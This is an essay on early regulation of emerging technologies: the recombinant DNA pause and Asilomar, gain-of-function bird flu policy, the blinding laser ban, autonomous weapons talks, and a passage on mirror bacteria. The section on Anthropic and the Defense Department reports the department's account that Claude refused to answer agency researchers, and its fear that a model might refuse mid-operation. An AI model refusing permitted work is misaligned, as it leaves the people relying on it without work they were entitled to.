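In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments until somebody had worked out how dangerous they were, although the experiments had not harmed anyone. This went further than the physicists had gone in 1940, when they kept fission results out of print but carried on with their experiments. In 2011, two laboratories had already made strains of bird flu that could pass between mammals before governments considered whether anyone should. The 1974 and 2011 episodes involved the same science, and the same American agency paid for much of the work, so they allow an unusually close comparison of early and late action.

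### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus, to bacterial DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, hoped to grow the combined DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and when Mertz described the plan on a summer course, the instructor called Berg to object. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz already had misgivings about genetic engineering and gave up the project. Berg then consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

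Some evidence about SV40 was reassuring. Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with the virus, and scientists who met in January 1973 saw no sign of unusual cancer rates among them, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). But the technique soon became much easier and no longer involved only SV40. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. After Boyer described its uses at a conference in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

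In their letter of July 1974, Berg's committee and several colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

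Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, calls the pause "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means nobody in a small and competitive field caught a rival cheating. Several circumstances made compliance easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most American ones depended on grants from NIH or the National Science Foundation. The pause left most genetic research alone, and a meeting seven months later would decide what came next, so a researcher who waited lost little. The people asking for restraint were also giving up experiments of their own, which helped. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped work already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

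### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and sixteen journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the end. The participants quarrelled. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained what lawsuits might follow an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, thought this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The next day they approved a provisional statement, with four or five people voting against it.

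The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* lifted most of the pause and replaced it with the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the one before.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
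| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be more harmful or to behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The new organism could cause significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, host organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
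| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

These rules were based on capability, since the containment level depended on what an experiment might produce. A few experiments stayed off limits at every level, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs and with genes for toxins.

The most original part of the scheme was the use of weakened hosts, bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escaped organism would die on its own. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, championed the idea. This safeguard is close to what Collingridge meant by a decision that is easy to correct. The organisers admitted that early estimates of risk would be partly intuitive. They therefore wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, and asked for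 research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the wild.

The day after the meeting, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson insisted on guidelines instead of a law partly because they would be easier to revise. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants. The public argument still intensified. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings and set up its own committee to check laboratories, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed.

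### How the rules loosened

Researchers had meanwhile begun to test the fears. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become an epidemic strain. NIH scientists also put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. They chose polyoma because even a tiny dose of the virus infects a mouse, which made the test sensitive. The bacteria did not infect the mice.

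NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and eased the requirements for work with *E. coli*. Most of the remaining restrictions ended in the early 1980s. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most. Walters blames the slow relaxation less on the strictness of the first rules than on the lack of any clear procedure for changing them. The scientists at Asilomar had wanted revisable rules, but the 1976 guidelines included no such procedure.

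Commercial competition also strained the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the guidelines by using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, and NIH penalised him through his grants. The threat of losing funding therefore had some effect, but it didn't deter everyone when the potential reward was large.

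### Needless alarm or sensible precaution?

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, concede that the people who saw no danger in 1975 were right. This goes against their own side, since Maxine Singer had helped to start the inquiry in 1973 and to organise Asilomar with Berg. Critics can add that some of the reassuring evidence was available at the time. Two British researchers told the meeting that K-12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one working group had made calculations similar to those that persuaded people at Falmouth, but the participants had too little time to absorb this evidence. The rules also restricted some of the experiments that could have shown how large the risk was.

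Defenders of Asilomar reply that nobody in 1975 could reliably estimate the harm, and that a delay of two or three years was a small loss. Berg and Singer think starting with strict rules helped the science, because it reassured officials and let them relax the rules as knowledge grew.

The safety record under strict rules can't show which of these readings is right, because nothing would be expected to go wrong under either. The record after the rules loosened is much more informative. According to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments by 2004 without any documented harm to public health from the technique, which is very strong evidence that the danger was small. The earlier caution could still have been reasonable, depending on what people could have known at the time and what they gave up by being cautious. The 1974 pause was well justified on both counts, because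 it was short and narrow and gave scientists time to compare what they knew. The 1978 rules are harder to justify, because by then the evidence from Falmouth was a year old and NIH still had not acted on it.

The meeting left out biological weapons and the wider ethics of genetic engineering. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, but the participants never formally discussed it. Berg and Singer say the agenda was deliberately narrow, partly because time was short and the applications were speculative. Leaving out gene therapy was reasonable, since NIH did not try it in an authorised experiment until 1990, but leaving out weapons is harder to defend. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons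 Convention came into effect only a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty and was secretly starting a programme to use the new genetics in weapons. Biologists could not have stopped that programme with containment rules, and they might not have agreed on anything if they had tried to address weapons.

### Bird flu: the result came before the decision

By 2011, H5N1, a type of bird flu, had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had caught it from birds, since it rarely spreads between people. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, reported making versions that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to find out whether the natural virus could acquire this ability and what warning signs to look for.

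At Asilomar in 1975, scientists feared that gene splicing might accidentally make a harmless bacterium dangerous, whereas the 2011 bird flu experiments were meant to make a virus spread more easily. Gene splicing's safety record is therefore weak evidence that experiments of this kind are safe.

NIH had approved the grants through ordinary scientific review, and nobody was required to assess separately whether the experiments were worth the risk. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council had already listed types of experiment that deserved special review, including those that make a germ more transmissible. The government created an advisory board on biosecurity in response, but by 2011 the government still did not require such a review before the work began.

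The board therefore first considered the studies after the papers had gone to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Three senior NIH officials, including Anthony Fauci, defended the research in a newspaper article that month. Fauci argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that the benefits of the research outweighed the risks. In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for a group that campaigns against such research, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) answers that the work could never have predicted the next pandemic, and complains that officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits only after the controversy had broken out. The second criticism is stronger because it holds even if Fauci was right about the benefits. In 2012 the agency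 that had funded the experiments was also the main judge of whether they had been worthwhile.

The plan to leave out details soon proved difficult because vaccine makers and health officials in countries with infected birds had good reason to want the full results, and no system existed for giving the details only to them. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board read revised papers and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence, under European rules that also cover missile parts, before he sent his paper to *Science*. It granted the licence, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

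Flu researchers agreed to halt their work in January 2012. The halt was supposed to last 60 days but lasted a year. Like the 1974 pause, it was voluntary, but it began after researchers had made the viruses, so it could prevent only further work.

### Review before funding and review before publication

A committee that reviews a funding proposal can only predict what capability an experiment will produce, but refusing does little harm. The researcher loses a grant, and no new virus is made that could escape. The committee can also ask for a safer version of the experiment instead. A committee that reviews a finished paper can read the results, but the virus already exists by then, so withholding the paper does nothing to prevent an accident. The laboratory's staff and the journal's referees also already know the main findings. Collingridge's dilemma can therefore arise within a single experiment.

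Review before publication can still hinder deliberate misuse. It worked for American physicists in 1940, who were more worried about Germany reading their research than about an accident. In 2012, nobody knew who might misuse the bird flu research, and the people who needed it were scattered around the world.

American policy has since moved towards controlling research at the funding stage. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell reported new rules, set out in two documents, in February 2013. One document set conditions that some H5N1 projects had to meet before the health department would fund them. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses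 that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous to mammals.

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which a panel of officials had to review such proposals before NIH could fund them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years and did not publish its deliberations. In 2019 reporters learned that it had approved further flu research by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

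The Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin remains disputed, renewed the argument. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reprinted news report, traces the policy of May 2024 partly to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The policy extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than in an earlier draft. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that the new policy deserved an A minus, but regretted that the public would not learn much about the riskiest projects.

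The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order told officials to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to write one, but they took more than fourteen months.

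### The position in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment meets the definition if it could seriously harm society and is either meant to produce one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, such as mirror bacteria. An independent body must review any proposal that might meet the definition, and an agency can fund the proposal only if the body concludes that it does not.

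The policy also addresses the main weakness of deciding in advance, which is that experiments can have unexpected results. Researchers whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they and their institutions can lose federal research funding for up to five years. For publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider extra review.

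The ban still depends on judgement, because another footnote tells officials to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Fauci and the critics disputed the same question in 2012. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), welcomes the policy and expects it to rule out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Lipsitch is less sure, saying in a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology fears the broad wording will obstruct preparation for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

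How strict the ban is will depend on guidance from the funding agencies. The deadlines for setting up the review body and issuing the guidance fell in October and November 2026, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

NIH is also preparing to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a single policy for all biohazards, including unmodified germs, with less paperwork for low-risk research. The policy would cover privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money.

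Both sets of rules would still leave out a company that takes no federal money, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation. This gap mattered less in 1975, when very few private laboratories used recombinant DNA. By 1995, American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research and the federal government $13.4 billion, according to figures in Walters's foreword.

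## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Governments have twice used the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to try to restrict a new kind of weapon early. Its members can add protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon. In 1995 they added a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. In 2014 they began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work on rules. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a protocol. The two weapons are very different, and the great powers were also on much better terms in 1995.

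### How the laser ban came about

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that most governments took such weapons for science fiction and paid little attention. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and took part in the later negotiations. In a 1988 memorandum reproduced by the ICRC, US Army lawyers cited the failure of Sweden's proposals as a sign that other countries did not want a prohibition.

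The ICRC responded by collecting evidence. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of laser engineers, eye specialists, psychiatrists, lawyers and officials. One meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Most participants in the last meeting favoured a new protocol, but governments remained reluctant. When they agreed to hold a conference to review the treaty, they wanted it to deal with landmines, and they left room for another subject only because Sweden kept pressing for it. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed having one.

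Two products then changed the discussion. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, and its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle and could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these discouraging developments helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer assume that the weapons were far off. Governments could now see the weapons, and hardly any soldiers depended on them yet.

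In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress asked the defense secretary, William Perry, to reject deliberate blinding. On September 1, three weeks before the conference, Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations. Governments adopted the protocol on October 13. The Army cancelled its rifle laser little more than a month after signing the first production contract. Arkin says the Army had expected the programme to cost $250 million.

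Doswald-Beck called the ban on blinding lasers the first time since 1868, when governments banned small exploding bullets, that they had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it in battle. Laser weapons had already come close to being used. Britain had put a laser meant to dazzle pilots on some warships in the early 1980s, and American troops took two types of prototype to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. A ban from 1899 also complicates the claim. Several governments renounced shells that spread poison gas that year, but their armies fired such shells in great numbers during the First World War.

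### What the protocol bans

The ICRC had proposed making it illegal to blind people as a method of warfare, whatever device a soldier used. Several governments would accept only a ban on a type of weapon. Britain and the United States already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and feared that under the ICRC's rule a soldier who blinded someone by accident might be charged with a war crime. They therefore considered that rule more burdensome than a ban on one type of weapon.

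The ban covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The American delegation thought it covered a weapon with several functions if one of them was blinding, while the French thought blinding had to be the only function. At the ICRC's urging, they settled this in the text, which covers weapons with blinding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

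Delegates also had to define blindness. The protocol sets the limit at eyesight worse than 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told them that this scale measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. They kept the number because some wanted a clear test for violations, and added that the loss must be irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. A commentary in Just Security objects that treatments for blindness are improving, so a law that condemns one technology may end up based on outdated assumptions. The definition allows for this fairly well, because an injury that doctors could correct would no longer count.

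The protocol still allows armies to use lasers for aiming and to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Blinding a soldier as a side effect is not a violation, although governments must take feasible precautions against it. They may not use the banned weapons or transfer them to anyone else, but the protocol does not prohibit making or storing them. Ten countries wanted to ban production too, but four objected, partly because such a ban would need inspections.

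The largest loophole is for lasers used against optical equipment. A laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars passes through the lenses and burns the eye behind them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call the blinding incidental, but campaigners at the conference thought the exemption left almost nothing regulated. The United States went further than the text required when it cancelled the Army's rifle laser, whose official purpose was to disable optical equipment.

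Governments gave up very little by banning blinding lasers. A Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The weapon had one repellent effect that was easy to understand. It would also have been cheap to copy, so a rich army's advantage might not have lasted. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, adds that a dazzling laser can often do the same job, and reports that no country had used a blinding laser in armed conflict. It is hard to know how much of this record to credit to the protocol, because armies might have done without the weapon anyway.

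### Too early to define

Campaigners hoped to repeat this success with autonomous weapons. When the treaty's members first met to discuss them, in May 2014, nobody had fully developed such a weapon, according to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015). Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to the delegates, also said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet but were years, not decades, away. It urged governments to follow the example of the laser protocol and ban them before they were developed.

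In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof took nearly the opposite view, that autonomous weapons already existed. Much of the disagreement came from the definition. Human Rights Watch meant weapons that choose targets "without meaningful human control", while Crootof counted any weapon that can draw its own conclusions from the information it gathers and then select and attack a target. A definition this broad covers some weapons already in service, such as naval guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Crootof complained that nobody had yet offered a coherent legal definition of autonomy. Without one, a government could reasonably say that it was too early to regulate, because a treaty banning weapons it didn't define might also ban a useful missile defence.

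Crootof also doubted that the laser ban was a good precedent, and listed twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to work. Only one, the energy of the campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are uniquely effective where people would react too slowly or could not survive. They do not necessarily cause worse injuries than other weapons, because autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon and a robot may fire ordinary bullets. Violations would also be difficult to detect, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ only in its software from one that doesn't.

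Human Rights Watch accepted that the two weapons differ but thought a ban on autonomous weapons was more urgent because they were revolutionary. Both can be right, since Human Rights Watch was arguing about what governments should do and Crootof about what they were likely to accept. Events over the next eleven years supported Crootof's forecast.

The problem of definition became more manageable. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible "instrument", a deliberately vague word that covers anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair circulated and revised a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That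 month the whole group agreed on a set of elements, but not on whether they should become law.

### Already in use

By then campaigners had changed their argument. In the joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International said that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and that governments should act before the weapons became entrenched. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director of international law, warned that it would be much harder to bring the weapons under control later, according to the Hungarian news report *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (Qubit, 2026).

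There is evidence that autonomous weapons have been used, but it is less clear than the Norinco leaflet. Qubit gives the example of drones in the Russia-Ukraine war in which AI takes control for the final approach. It calls these semi-autonomous, and a person may already have chosen the target. Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza proposed targets, which is different from attacking them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts but not yet on a large scale. An explainer by the Turkish outlet Anews says that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

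The new argument makes the danger harder to dismiss, but it also makes a ban less likely. One factor on Crootof's list is whether armed forces have already adopted a weapon, because they seldom give up one they rely on. The laser campaign succeeded in the few months after governments could see the weapon but before their armies had bought many. Autonomous weapons may have had almost no such interval, since automatic defences were in service before the talks began and armies added autonomy gradually. Agreeing on definitions earlier would have helped, but the main military powers might still have refused to sign anything binding.

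### The conference of November 2026

Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

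The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ended after 4 a.m. on November 21. Its 128 member countries gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference therefore left open whether the result will be a treaty. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

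Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

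The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. According to Anews, it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This is narrower than the ban campaigners sought in 2015, and it would allow most missile defences, much as the laser protocol allowed rangefinders. But a weapon that finds and attacks people is far more useful to an army than a blinding laser was, so the concession may not be enough to win governments' agreement.

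Supporters could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In the 1990s, governments dissatisfied with the treaty's rules on landmines similarly went outside it and negotiated their own ban. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five countries bordering Russia have recently left it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise attract most governments but few of the main producers.

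### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty point out that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Using a weapon in a place where it cannot meet these requirements is already illegal, and opponents see no reason to ban it where it can, especially since a machine might aim more accurately than a frightened soldier. They also fear that a treaty written around present technology would soon be out of date.

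Hammerton explains in *LAWS Need Laws* that the US Defense Department's own directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation, proposes that international experts write a manual on how existing law applies to these weapons, citing earlier manuals such as one on naval warfare from 1913. A manual would be quicker to write and easier to revise than a treaty, but governments that disliked it could ignore it.

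The laser negotiations provide some of the best evidence against relying on general principles. Sweden and India believed that existing law prohibited blinding lasers, while the US Army's lawyers had concluded from the same law that the weapons were legal. Sweden argued in 1994 that a general principle is not enough when people need a definite answer about a new weapon. Governments that disagreed about the existing law still agreed on a specific rule.

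Autonomous weapons make those principles harder to apply, because the person who switches one on may not know what, when or where it will strike. Somebody still has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and it is unclear how an operator could do so for a target nobody has chosen yet. The case for relying on existing law is persuasive for a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but much weaker for a drone that searches a town for people. The ICRC's proposal concentrates on weapons like the drone.

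### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 limits on military AI also became an issue in an American contract. Anthropic's models were already running on classified military systems, and its terms prohibited using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on February 26 the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from a later court opinion.

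The department's demand relied on the same position the United States took in Geneva, that existing law sets the right limits. Where the law on autonomous weapons is unclear, "any lawful use" lets the government interpret it, whereas Anthropic's terms would have settled part of the question in advance. The two sides also describe those terms differently. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in November that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account.

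On March 3 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department relied on two laws and ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Removing them was difficult. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes CNBC reporting that the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. The kind of entrenchment Collingridge described can evidently develop within a few years.

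On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation made under one law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under a second law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe 2026) explains that the majority read this law as not requiring hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice. The department had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. It feared that lives would be lost if a model refused during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

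After the appeals court's ruling, a department spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In November, Michael gave a narrower answer, ruling out war and supply chain activities and the things Anthropic refuses to do. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

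A contract can limit a present use within weeks, without the consent of 128 governments. But it covers only one supplier, and the customer can go to another. Critics can also fairly ask why a company's executives should decide what an elected government's armed forces may do, though the alternative in this case was to let the department decide. If Anthropic wins its appeal, the court can lift the exclusion but cannot make the department buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Lasting limits would have to come from Congress or a treaty, and governments at the Geneva talks will not decide before 2028 whether to make the limits discussed there binding.

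## Mirror bacteria: rules for an organism nobody can yet make

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Unlike autonomous weapons, mirror bacteria do not exist yet, so they are a more direct test of whether people can agree on rules for a capability in advance.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, as a left hand mirrors a right. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order. Chemists call this property chirality. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Molecules in the body interact largely according to their shape, so one form often cannot replace the other. For example, mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories,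 because human enzymes cannot break it down.

A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules. A laboratory might eventually make one, but evolution could not produce one from known life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that mirror bacteria could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Many of its defences depend on first cutting foreign proteins into pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. If whole mirror bacteria behaved the same way, they might multiply unchecked in people and animals, and perhaps in plants.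 Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

Mirror bacteria would also struggle to feed on much of the food in nature, which would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria can live on those. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. Few existing antibiotics would work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Chemists could probably develop new ones, but nobody could treat every affected species.

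At Asilomar in 1975, biologists relied partly on weakened organisms that would die outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues do not trust this safeguard for mirror bacteria. It might fail through evolution or human error, and once one laboratory had made a mirror bacterium, another could make one without the safeguard.

### The scientists who changed their minds

A 299-page technical report accompanied the short article in *Science*. Most of the 38 scientists had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had hoped to create them. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers who helped found a network for building synthetic cells in 2018 recall starting work on a "mirror cell" around that time.

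The geneticist George Church, another of the 38, had written enthusiastically about the idea in *Regenesis*, his 2012 book with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Church and Regis thought mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not affect other life. The same property is now the reason for the fear, because an immune system or a predator has to interact with a bacterium to stop it. People who give up their own ambition are more persuasive than people who never wanted the technology, but they could still be wrong about the biology.

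### How far away it is

In their *Science* article, Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health in the spring of 2025. Glickstein (2026) gives the same range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November. The estimates are not fully independent, since the biologist Matthew Nicotra worked on both the *Science* article and the RAND guide. The range also stayed the same over the year and a half between the two publications, which suggests it is a rough judgement, so ten years is not a guaranteed minimum.

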